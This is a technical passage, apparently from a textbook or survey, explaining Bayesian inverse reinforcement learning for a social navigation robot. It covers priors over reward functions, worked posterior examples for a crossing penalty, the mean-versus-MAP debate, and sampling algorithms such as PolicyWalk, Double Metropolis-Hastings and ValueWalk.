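In the airport hall, suppose an operator takes the detour on 80% of walks and loses at most 0.5 per walk on average. If $c$ is above 3, the average loss is $0.2(c-3)$, so $c$ can be at most 5.5. If $c$ is below 3, the average loss is $0.8(3-c)$, so $c$ must be at least about 2.4. A second operator crosses on 60% of walks and loses at most 0.6 on average, which puts $c$ between 1.5 and 4. Both limits hold only if $c$ is between about 2.4 and 4, so the second operator's walks lower the upper limit from 5.5 to 4 even though most of them are crossings.

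Kim and colleagues prove that the set of remaining rewards never grows as demonstrators are added. They also give conditions under which it comes arbitrarily close to the set that a perfect demonstrator would leave, even if no demonstrator is close to perfect. In cases they construct, maximum entropy IRL with a separate $\beta$ for each demonstrator and a ranking-based method both keep a fixed error however good the data become. These cases do not show how often this happens in practice. The experiments used grid worlds and language models, not robots.

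The method depends on the declared limits. If $c$ is really 5, the second operator loses 1.2 per walk, and a declared limit of 0.6 permanently excludes the true reward. If the limits are very loose, the method excludes almost no rewards. Declaring a limit may be easier than choosing $\beta$ when a supervisor can judge an operator's skill, but the limit is in units of the unknown reward, so the supervisor has to guess the trade-offs the robot is supposed to learn. The method also returns a set of rewards without probabilities, so it does not show whether a penalty of 2.4 is more likely than one of 3.9.

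## The posterior distribution over reward functions

Declared limits on suboptimality leave a range of crossing penalties, whereas Bayesian IRL gives each penalty a probability. Ramachandran and Amir multiply a prior over rewards by the noisy-choice likelihood of the demonstrations:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a,R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a',R))}$$

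The formula uses $\propto$ ("proportional to") because it leaves out the division by $P(D)$. It also leaves out the transition probabilities because they are the same for every candidate reward and cancel out, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

This formula can penalise the constant reward, which passes Ng and Russell's test. Under a constant reward all actions have the same Q-value, so under the model the operator chooses among them at random. With five actions, a 20-step demonstration then has a probability of $5^{-20}$, or about $10^{-14}$. A reward that gives each demonstrated action a probability of one half makes the same demonstration about 90 million times more likely. One purposeful demonstration is therefore enough to make a constant reward very improbable, unless the prior strongly favours it. Nearly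 constant rewards also become less probable, but by a smaller factor, because they imply nearly random movement.

### What each prior assumes about a floor plan

Ramachandran and Amir assign a reward to each state rather than each action, because demonstrations usually contain little information about the value of individual actions. On a floor plan, this means one number per cell. They propose five priors, and the cells' rewards are independent under all of them except the Ising prior.

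| Prior | Form | Assumption about the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | constant for $-R_{\max} \le r \le R_{\max}$ | Strong likes and dislikes are as common as weak ones |
| Gaussian | $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$ | Most cells matter a little, and extreme values are very rare |
| Laplace | $\exp(-\lvert r\rvert/b)$ | Most cells hardly matter, but a few matter a lot |
| Beta | $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$ with $x = r/R_{\max}$ | Cells are either close to worthless or close to being a goal |
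| Ising | $\exp\left(-J\sum R(s)R(s') - H\sum R(s)\right)$ | Neighbouring cells have related rewards |

Under the uniform prior, about 500 cells in a hall of 1,000 are expected to have rewards larger than $R_{\max}/2$ in absolute value, although most of a real hall is plain floor, where rewards should be near zero. Ramachandran and Amir also suggest dropping the limit $R_{\max}$ and giving every reward the same weight, but this does not work with the likelihood above. Adding the same constant to every cell's reward does not change the likelihood, so the posterior's total weight is infinite and it has no mean. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, reject the unlimited prior for a similar reason.

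The Gaussian and Laplace priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to extreme rewards. If both have the same standard deviation, then on average three or four cells in the hall lie more than four standard deviations from zero under the Laplace prior, compared with one cell in about 16 halls under the Gaussian prior. The Laplace prior is therefore better suited to a hall where people walk almost anywhere but keep clear of a few information monitors.

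Ramachandran and Amir recommend the Beta prior for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. Their formula does not quite match this description because it is symmetric, making high rewards as likely as low ones. It puts about a fifth of the cells in the top tenth of the reward range, which would give the hall about 200 goals. A Beta distribution skewed toward low rewards would fit better.

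The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. $J$ controls how strongly neighbouring cells depend on each other, and $H$ biases all rewards up or down. In this formula, neighbours tend to be alike if $J$ is negative. For example, suppose $J = -0.05$ and every cell has a reward of 1 except for 16 cells with a reward of $-1$. If those 16 cells form a 4-by-4 block, 16 pairs of neighbours have different rewards, compared with 64 pairs if the cells are scattered. The prior makes the block about 120 times as likely as any one scattered arrangement. Favouring blocks is reasonable for discomfort, which usually covers an area around people.

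Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on simulated adventure games, in which neighbouring states differ in a single fact, such as whether the player has a key. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors. Building rewards from features strengthens the assumption that neighbouring states have similar rewards, since every cell within a metre of a person shares one weight. The prior then covers a handful of weights instead of the rewards of 1,000 separate cells.

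A uniform prior treats all reward values in its range as equally likely, but it can still favour some policies over others. If the crossing penalty is uniform between 0 and 10, and the detour is better when the penalty is above 4, the prior probability that the detour is better is 60%. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this happens in some MDPs, whether or not the demonstrator makes mistakes.

Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that give every policy equal weight and work out the resulting mean reward. For a demonstrator who never errs, this reward is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there, up to rescaling. A robot with this reward repeats the recorded actions wherever it can. When they reversed the direction of each movement action in a test on a 10-by-10 grid, the resulting policy still tended to replay the demonstrator's actions, which is close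 to behaviour cloning. The result suggests that a reward carries over to a new hall largely because of the designer's assumptions, such as that all conversations share one weight, and a prior without them loses much of this advantage.

### Two routes and three possible penalties

A small example shows how the parts of the model fit together. A robot can take a 6-metre route through a group, with one crossing, or a 10-metre route around it. The reward is

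$$R = -\text{length} - w \times \text{crossings}$$

The penalty $w$ is 0, 4 or 8, each with a prior probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.5$. An operator demonstrates three walks, of which the first two go around and the third goes through.

The route around is worth $-10$ and the route through is worth $-6-w$, so the difference is $w - 4$ and

$$P(\text{around} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(w-4)}}$$

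The likelihood of the three walks is $P(\text{around} \mid w)^2 \times P(\text{through} \mid w)$. As the prior is equal for all three values, the posterior is each likelihood divided by their sum, 0.230:

| $w$ | $P(\text{around})$ | $P(\text{through})$ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.1250 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0925 | 0.40 |

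The mean of $w$ is about 5.4. A robot that plans with the mean goes around the group, because the detour is the better route whenever $w$ is above 4. The MAP estimate is exactly 4, which makes both routes worth $-10$, so a robot that plans with it could take either.

The value $w = 4$ acts as the constant reward here, since it predicts that the operator chooses between the detour and the crossing at random. Its posterior probability is high because two detours and one crossing are close to an even split. If the operator had taken the detour all three times, the posterior probability would have been only 0.15 for $w = 4$ and 0.84 for $w = 8$.

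Assuming a perfect demonstrator gives a strangely certain result for the same three inconsistent walks. The detours rule out $w = 0$ and the crossing rules out $w = 8$, so all the posterior probability falls on $w = 4$, where the operator has no preference between detouring and crossing.

The result also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the posterior is about 0.26, 0.34 and 0.39, which is flatter because each walk is weaker evidence. The mean falls to 4.5, still high enough for the robot to take the detour. The MAP estimate rises from 4 to 8 because a less reliable operator needs a stronger preference to take the detour two times out of three. That rate corresponds to a penalty of 5.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 10.9 at $\beta = 0.1$.

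A designer who does not know $\beta$ can give it a prior too and infer it together with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) do in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. If the prior in the example makes $\beta$ equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, the three walks raise the probability of 0.1 to 61%. Averaging over both values gives the penalties posterior probabilities of 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40, and the mean penalty is 4.9.

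More demonstrations cannot correct a prior that gives the true reward zero probability. Suppose the operator's true penalty is 5.4, which the prior excludes, and $\beta$ is 0.5, so that the true detour rate is two in three. After 20 detours in 30 walks, the posterior probability of $w = 4$ is 95%, and the posterior mean has dropped to 4.2, which is further from 5.4 than it was after three walks.

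### Why the mean reward is enough for planning

Averaging the penalties discards most of the posterior, but Ramachandran and Amir show that the average contains everything the robot needs to minimise its expected loss. Under a reward $R$, the loss of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is how far it falls short of the best policy:

$$L(s, R, \pi) = V^*(s,R) - V^\pi(s,R)$$

The policy loss is the sum of this over all states. The theorem is that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward $\bar R = \mathbb{E}[R \mid D]$ has the lowest expected policy loss. The proof has three steps:

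1. Write $P_\pi$ for the transition matrix under $\pi$. The value of a fixed policy is $V^\pi(R) = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, which is linear in the reward. Its average over the posterior is therefore its value under the average reward, $\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s,R)] = V^\pi(s,\bar R)$.
2. The expected loss in state $s$ is $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s,R)] - V^\pi(s,\bar R)$. The robot's choice of policy does not affect $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s,R)]$, so minimising the loss means maximising $V^\pi(s,\bar R)$.
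3. The optimal policy for $\bar R$ maximises $V^\pi(s,\bar R)$ in every state at once, so it also minimises the sum.

In the two-route example with $\beta = 0.5$, going around has a loss of 4 if $w$ is 0 and no loss otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.22. Going through has a loss of 4 if $w$ is 8, so its expected loss is 1.61. The difference, 1.39, equals the mean penalty minus 4.

The proof assumes that the transitions and discount factor are known and are the same for every candidate reward. If each candidate were paired with a different model of how the crowd moves, a policy's value would depend on both the reward and the model, and the mean reward would no longer be enough to choose the best policy. The proof also assumes that the objective is to minimize expected loss and that the robot learns nothing more about the reward while it navigates.

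Averaging also requires all candidates to use a common scale. Because demonstrations identify only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, the designer can give the candidate $w = 0$ a penalty of 10 points per metre instead of 1, and divide $\beta$ by 10 for that candidate, without changing how well it fits the three walks. However, that candidate then counts ten times as much in the average. The mean penalties become 1.49 per metre and 5.39 per crossing, which gives the route through the group an expected reward of $-14.3$ and the route around it $-14.9$. The robot now cuts through the group, although the evidence has not changed. Fixing the penalty per metre at 1 for every candidate avoids this, but it is an assumption about how to compare an operator who cares strongly about everything with one who does not.

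Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every norm, meaning every standard way of combining the losses in different states into one number. Their argument supports it only for the sum. A counterexample has two halls and two equally likely rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$. In each hall, the robot can pass on the left or the right:

| Choice | Loss under $R_1$ | Loss under $R_2$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
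| Hall A, left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hall A, right | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Hall B, left | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Hall B, right | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |

The optimal policy for the mean reward goes left in both halls. Its total loss is 10 under either reward, the lowest possible average. If only the larger of the two halls' losses counts, this policy still loses 10 under either reward, but going left in hall A and right in hall B loses 11 under $R_1$ and nothing under $R_2$, an average of 5.5. The sum is usually the natural measure for navigation, since interrupting a conversation in one hall does not make interrupting one in another any less bad. The states can also have different weights, for example according to how busy they are, and the policy still has the lowest average total loss because it is optimal in all of them at once.

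Lazzati and Metelli show that the mean reward is still the right one to plan with if the transitions change, or if the robot has to keep some other quantity below a limit. A robot that moves from Schiphol to Frankfurt can therefore keep using the mean reward, as long as people's preferences are the same there.

A policy with low expected loss can still fall short of the optimal policy under the true reward. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested posterior-mean policies in 100 random 8-by-8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They scored policies under the true reward, with random behaviour at 0 and the optimal policy at 100. With a sampler accurate enough to serve as their reference, the posterior-mean policy scored 75.

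When they averaged the scores over the posterior instead, the posterior-mean policy got 112 and the truly optimal policy only 64. Scores above 100 are possible because the true reward sets the scale. The optimal policy does badly by this measure because it enters cells that the demonstrations never covered, where the posterior allows for negative rewards. Avoiding those cells seems sensible in a crowded hall, although the robot gives up some good routes. The posterior was accurate in these tests, with its 90% intervals containing the true reward of a state 89% of the time. But the simulated demonstrators followed the assumed noise model exactly, and airport operators will not do so.

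### Ng and Russell's algorithm as a MAP estimate

Ramachandran and Amir state a theorem that Ng and Russell's algorithm gives a MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. They omit the proof for lack of space.

The part about the prior is easy to check. Taking logarithms of the posterior turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(R \mid D) = \log P(D \mid R) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_s |R(s)| + \text{constant}$$

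Ng and Russell maximise the gap in value between the best and next-best actions, minus a penalty of $\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$. A Laplace prior with scale $b$ adds the same penalty to the log posterior if $\lambda = 1/b$. A designer who asks for a sparse reward is therefore assuming that most cells have rewards close to zero.

The match between the gap and the likelihood is less exact. Suppose an operator takes one detour in the two-route example, with $\beta = 0.5$, $w$ limited to between 0 and 10, and a penalty of $0.1w$. If the data term is $\beta$ times the gap, the objective is $0.5(w-4) - 0.1w$, which is highest at $w = 10$. With the noisy-choice likelihood, the objective is highest at $w \approx 6.8$, because once the detour is already very likely, increasing $w$ hardly improves the fit. The equivalence therefore seems to hold only if the likelihood rises exponentially with the gap.

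Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that several IRL methods can be written as MAP estimation. They replace the likelihood with $\exp(\beta f(D,R))$, where $f$ can be any measure of how well a reward fits the demonstrations. With suitable choices of $f$, maximum entropy IRL and Ng and Russell's method for sampled paths become MAP estimates with a uniform prior, and a related margin method becomes one with a Gaussian prior. This is partly relabelling, because maximising any objective is the same as maximising its exponential, but it is useful for identifying the prior that each method implies.

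*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) combines a Gaussian prior with a demonstrator who never errs. The posterior is then the Gaussian restricted to rewards that explain the policy, and its peak can be found efficiently by convex quadratic programming. However, if the Gaussian is centred on zero and ties count as optimal, the peak is the zero reward, which makes every path equally good and is therefore not a useful summary of the posterior.

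### Mean or most probable reward

A path planner usually needs a single cost map, so someone has to choose a summary of the posterior. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that either the mean or the MAP reward can come from the same set of posterior samples. SPENCER used the MAP estimate.

Each summary is best for a different loss. The mean minimises both the expected squared error of the reward and the expected policy loss, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The MAP estimate is best if every wrong reward is equally bad, however close it is to the truth. That standard is odd for a robot, because a penalty of 7.9 is almost as good as the true value of 8, while a penalty of 0 sends the robot through the group.

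Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks. Suppose $w$ is 0 with probability 0.4, and 7, 8 or 9 with probability 0.2 each. The MAP estimate is 0, so the robot takes the 6-metre route through the group, with an expected loss of 2.4. The mean is 4.8, so the robot goes around, with an expected loss of 1.6. No candidate has a penalty near 4.8, so the mean describes the operator badly, but it leads to the better action.

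Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over all rewards, including the infinitely many that do not fit the demonstrations, so it can produce a policy that contradicts them. In their example, a chain of five states, one action moves right with a probability of 0.6 and left with a probability of 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The leftmost state has a reward of 0.1, the rightmost 1, and the rest 0, so the best policy is to keep trying to move right. The demonstrations show this action once in every state, and only the rewards of the two end states are unknown. The MAP reward reproduces the policy, but the mean reward makes returning the better action in the leftmost state.

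This example favours MAP more than it appears to. Choi and Kim use Gaussian priors centred on the true values, with a variance of 1, and write that the prior mean equals the true reward. But they restrict both rewards to between 0 and 1, where such broad Gaussians are nearly flat, so the prior means are about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right. The peak of the prior does match the true rewards, which favours the MAP estimate. Their result for a uniform prior is better evidence because that prior has no peak. MAP still reproduced the policy, while the posterior mean was wrong in two states.

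The posterior mean reward can disagree with the demonstrations only if the noise model allows some of them to be mistakes. If two rewards make the same policy optimal, so does their average. A model that allowed no errors would keep only rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal, so their mean would make it optimal too. The robot should follow the mean despite the disagreement if the operator might have made mistakes, but $\beta$ should be raised if the operator is known to make none.

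Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in simulation. An agent moved around a grid in which each block of cells had its own weight, and its moves failed 30% of the time. Each data set had 10 paths of 50 steps, and the results are averages over 10 data sets:

| Grid and number of weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Policy loss, mean | Policy loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
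| 24×24, 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24×24, 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32×32, 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32×32, 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 24×24, 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24×24, 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32×32, 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32×32, 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

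The MAP estimate had a lower policy loss than the posterior mean in seven of the eight comparisons. With the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights every time, although Choi and Kim write that MAP was consistently better by both measures.

The results with the Gaussian prior are puzzling, because the true weights came from that prior. If the likelihood had also been right and the computation exact, the posterior mean would have had the lowest possible average policy loss. With only 10 data sets, chance may explain part of the difference. The likelihood also allowed for errors, although the demonstrator followed an optimal policy, and the sampler may have estimated the mean inaccurately. The experiment is therefore evidence that MAP can be the better choice in practice when the noise model is wrong or sampling is slow, but it does not refute the theorem.

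The second test was a simplified car race with five features. One simulated expert drove fast, with a reward weight of 0.1 on speed and 1 on reaching the goal. Both methods overestimated the weight on speed, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for MAP. The small difference between these estimates affected how long the car took to finish, because a car rewarded for speed can collect more reward by staying on the track. The expert needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, the MAP policy 25 and the mean policy 33. For a slower expert, both methods found weights close to the true ones. A navigating robot could similarly delay reaching its destination if its reward for walking with the crowd were slightly too high.

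### The 2007 experiments and a retest

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with rewards drawn from Gaussian distributions. They used two agents as demonstrators: one stopped learning early, and the other planned too few steps ahead. From the agents' recorded behaviour, they estimated the posterior mean of the reward under a uniform prior and compared it with the reward estimated by Ng and Russell's algorithm.

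They measured reward loss, the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and policy loss, the difference in value between the optimal and learned policies under the true reward. The Bayesian method had substantially lower reward and policy loss for both demonstrators, even though its uniform prior did not match the Gaussian distributions from which the true rewards were drawn.

The comparison mainly shows the benefit of allowing for errors, since Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal demonstrator. It does not separate the effect of the likelihood from that of using the mean. Reward loss, unlike policy loss, may also exaggerate the difference, because it penalizes a reward that has the right pattern but the wrong scale. The random MDPs also lack the layout of a building, where a robot can move only to neighbouring cells.

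In a separate check on a 16-state MDP, Ramachandran and Amir generated many rewards, kept those that led the demonstrator to produce the same path, and plotted them next to samples from the posterior. The two sets looked very similar for two arbitrary states. This is a good way to test a posterior because it doesn't depend on the formula for the likelihood, but they compared the sets by eye and on only one small problem.

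Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis got much less favourable results when they implemented the method. They tested it on random MDPs and mazes, with demonstrators who followed the noisy-choice rule, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The method worked best when it started from Ng and Russell's solution, but improved on that solution only slightly. On average, the resulting policies were no better than the demonstrator's, and many were significantly worse. By contrast, Ramachandran's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), cites a comparison in which Bayesian IRL was the best general IRL algorithm.

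Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blame the 2007 method's poor performance on its restrictive prior, but the likelihood is a more probable cause. Their version of the method scores a reward by $\exp(\beta\sum Q)$, which omits the denominator needed to compare rewards fairly. Their own method keeps the denominator and infers $\beta$ along with the reward. The policies it learned clearly outperformed the demonstrators, even those already close to optimal.

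## Computing the posterior

The posterior in the two-route example took a few lines of arithmetic because there were three candidate penalties and two routes of known length. Computing it for a floor plan is much harder, because the likelihood of a candidate reward depends on its Q-values, and finding them means solving the whole decision problem under that reward. In a hall of 1,000 cells with five actions, one pass of value iteration updates 5,000 Q-values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each pass removes about a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 44 passes, or 220,000 updates for a single candidate.

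There are also too many possible reward functions to try them all. Even with only three possible rewards per cell, the hall would have $3^{1000}$ of them. Bayesian IRL methods therefore sample from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it, and much of the research is about doing this with fewer decision problems to solve.

### PolicyWalk

The algorithm of Ramachandran and Amir, PolicyWalk, is a form of MCMC. It moves at random through the space of rewards and spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. The rewards lie on a grid with spacing $\delta$:

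1. Start from a random reward $R$ and compute its optimal policy $\pi$.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward $\tilde R$, which differs from $R$ by $\delta$ in one cell.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy $\pi$ under $\tilde R$.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one $\pi$ prescribes, $\pi$ is no longer optimal. In that case, find the new optimal policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, starting from $\pi$.
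5. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1,\ P(\tilde R \mid D)/P(R \mid D)\}$, and otherwise stay at $R$. Return to step 2.

The average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean. Step 5 needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so $P(D)$ cancels. In the two-route example, the likelihoods of the penalties 0, 4 and 8 were 0.0125, 0.125 and 0.0925. A walk at 4 accepts a move to 8 with probability 0.74 and a move to 0 with probability 0.10, and always accepts a move back to 4. In the long run it spends 54% of its time at 4, which matches the posterior probability of that penalty.

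Keeping the current policy saves work because the Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward. If the reward of one cell rises by $\delta$, the value of each state rises by $\delta$ times the discounted number of visits to that cell when the robot follows $\pi$ from that state. The algorithm can compute this increase without planning. In the airport example, the detour was the better path for every crossing penalty above 1.98, so changing the penalty from 5 to 5.1 leaves the policy unchanged. Only a change that crosses 1.98 requires a new policy, which usually differs so little from the old one that a few steps of policy iteration are enough to find it. The saving is probably smaller in a wide hall, where many paths are almost equally good and a small change in the reward can easily alter the best action in some state.

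The small steps also make consecutive samples nearly identical. For this reason, Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples when they ran PolicyWalk on a nine-cell grid in 2024.

### The polynomial-time theorem

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with $N$ states, PolicyWalk gets within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps from any starting point. The proof assumes a uniform prior between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

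The proof uses an earlier result about distributions whose logarithm is nearly concave, which means that it has roughly one hill, with dips no deeper than some slack $b$. The bound on the number of steps grows as $e^{2b}$, because the walk may have to cross the dips. A fixed policy has linear Q-values and creates no dips, so they come only from changes in the optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir bound them by

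$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

If $R_{\max}$ stays fixed, $b$ grows with $N$ and the bound becomes exponential. If $R_{\max}$ is proportional to $1/N$, $b$ is constant. (The $N$ in this formula should be the number of demonstrated steps, so the proof also assumes that there are no more of these than states.)

A constant $b$ can still be far too large. With 1,000 states, $R_{\max} = 1/1000$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $b$ is 20 and $e^{2b}$ is about $2\times10^{17}$.

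Ramachandran and Amir write that the limit on $R_{\max}$ is "not really a restriction", since multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. The policy is indeed unchanged, but with $\beta$ fixed, limiting the rewards to small values changes the posterior. With the numbers above, the Q-values of two actions differ by at most 0.018, so under the model the demonstrator acts almost at random, with the best action at most 1.8% more likely than the worst.

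In the two-route example, if every reward is 1,000 times smaller and $\beta$ is still 0.5, each penalty has a posterior probability of about one third after the three walks. Scaled back up by 1,000, the mean penalty is 4.0 instead of 5.4, and the two routes are practically tied. Raising $\beta$ by the same factor would restore the original posterior, but it would also bring back the exponential bound, because $b$ depends on the product $\beta R_{\max}$. The theorem therefore guarantees fast convergence only when each demonstrated step carries very little information. PolicyWalk may still converge quickly in other cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

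### The normalising sum

The proof omits the reward-dependent denominator of the noisy-choice likelihood, but this mistake can be fixed. With the denominator included, the log-likelihood is still concave in the reward for a fixed policy, and changing the policy alters it by a bounded amount, so the same argument works with twice the slack.

Leaving the denominator out of the algorithm itself is more serious. With five actions it is a sum of five terms, which takes very little compute once the Q-values are available. The sum becomes hard to compute when the likelihood scores whole paths in a continuous space, because it then covers every path the operator could have taken. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, call this problem doubly intractable because $P(D)$ requires a sum over all rewards, and each reward requires its own sum over all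 paths. $P(D)$ cancels in the ratio of step 5, but the sum over paths does not.

They sort earlier methods into those that ignore the sum, those that estimate it from randomly sampled paths, and those that replace it with the term for the best path. The two-route example is small enough to compare two of these shortcuts with the exact answer:

| Denominator | $w=0$ | $w=4$ | $w=8$ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
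| Exact | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| Ignored | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Best route only | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 4.4 |

Without the denominator, the robot infers a very low penalty for crossing a group, even though the operator took the detour on two of three walks. Under this shortcut, a detour can never count as evidence for a high penalty, because the penalty does not appear in the detour's reward. Using only the best route is less harmful, but it favours $w = 4$ because it ignores a second route that is equally good at that value.

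Hoegerman and Losey prove that ignoring the sum is safe if it is the same for every reward. For linear rewards with weight vectors of length 1, they state that this requires the feature totals of the possible paths to form a sphere centred on zero. Strictly, the totals need to be spread evenly in every direction. Lengths and intrusion counts are never negative, so typical navigation features do not meet this condition. Of the other two shortcuts, random sampling works better when the demonstrator's $\beta$ is low, and using the best path works better when it is high, because random samples then tend to miss the few paths that dominate the sum.

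Their own method, Double Metropolis-Hastings, avoids computing the sum. For each proposed weight vector $w'$, a second random walk generates an artificial path $\tilde\xi$ that a demonstrator with those weights might take. For a single demonstration $\xi$, the robot then moves from $w$ to $w'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(w')\,P(\xi \mid w')\,P(\tilde\xi \mid w)}{P(w)\,P(\xi \mid w)\,P(\tilde\xi \mid w')}\right\}$$

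The sum for $w$ and the sum for $w'$ each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel. With several demonstrations, exact cancellation needs a separate artificial path for each demonstration. The published algorithm is approximate because it generates one path and counts it repeatedly.

Hoegerman and Losey tested the method on robot arms, not on navigation. In three simulated tasks, 100 simulated people each gave three demonstrations. Ignoring the sum gave the largest error in the weights in every task, and the new method gave the smallest. In a study in which 10 people physically corrected an arm, the new method again inferred the weights most accurately when it took into account that each correction builds on the previous ones. On a small test problem, the new method took 20% longer than the shortcuts for the same number of steps.

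### Searching for the peak

Choi and Kim avoid sampling by using gradient ascent to find a peak of the posterior, the MAP estimate. They prove that $Q^*$ is differentiable with respect to the reward for almost every reward. Rewards that share an optimal policy form a region in which $Q^*$ is linear, so differentiability can fail only at boundaries between regions.

Their algorithm stores each policy it finds, together with the inequalities that define its region. If the next reward satisfies a stored set of inequalities, the algorithm reuses that policy instead of solving the decision problem again. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast.

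The gradient method also handled larger problems than the sampler. On grids of 576 and 1,024 cells with a separate weight for each cell, it reached policy losses of 0.40 and 0.87 with the Gaussian prior. Choi and Kim give no results for the sampler at these sizes. However, the gradient method returns a single reward with no measure of uncertainty, and it can stop at a local maximum.

### Fewer unknowns

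Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, also reduce computation by concentrating sampling on states near the demonstrations, because demonstrations rarely contain enough information to infer the reward over the entire state space. Their sampler converged substantially faster than the original method and found solutions of the same quality. However, the inferred reward far from the recorded paths depends mostly on the prior, which limits the robot when it has to plan a path through another part of the hall.

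Gaussian processes reduce the number of unknowns by linking states with similar features. A Gaussian process treats the rewards of all states as jointly Gaussian, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two states depend on each other. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use the kernel

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Lambda_i (x_i - x'_i)^2\right)$$

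where $x$ and $x'$ are the feature values of the two states. The method learns the relevance $\Lambda_i$ of each feature from the demonstrations. If $\Lambda_i$ is near zero, feature $i$ has almost no effect on the reward.

The method estimates rewards only at a limited number $m$ of feature combinations, called inducing points, and interpolates the rest. Inverting the kernel matrix takes time proportional to $m^3$, but the time for interpolation grows only linearly with the number of states. The method still has to solve a decision problem for each reward it tries.

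A Gaussian process can represent rewards that a weighted sum of the same features cannot. In a simulated highway test, the driver had to go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. Speed and distance interact similarly for a social robot. Driving fast is fine in an empty hall, and passing close to someone may be fine at low speed, but passing close to someone at high speed is not.

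With artificial demonstrations, the Gaussian process did modestly better than earlier methods on the training highways, but much better on new ones. It also did better with human demonstrations. This is one of the few tests of these algorithms with moving traffic and human demonstrators, although all the other vehicles drove at constant speed.

Levine and colleagues keep only the most likely reward, so their method discards the uncertainty estimates that a Gaussian process could provide. They suggest that future work could use these estimates to learn policies that avoid areas where the reward is uncertain.

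### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards takes one line:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

For example, suppose a step has a Q-value of $-5$ and leads to a cell where the best Q-value is $-4.44$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for the step must be $-5 + 0.9 \times 4.44$, or about $-1$.

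ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, proposes a complete set of Q-values and computes the rewards from them. It then takes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior probability from the rewards, and accepts or rejects both together. Evenly spread Q-values do not correspond to evenly spread rewards, so the prior has to include a correction:

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P)$$

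Here $\bar P$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next under the policy that the Q-values imply.

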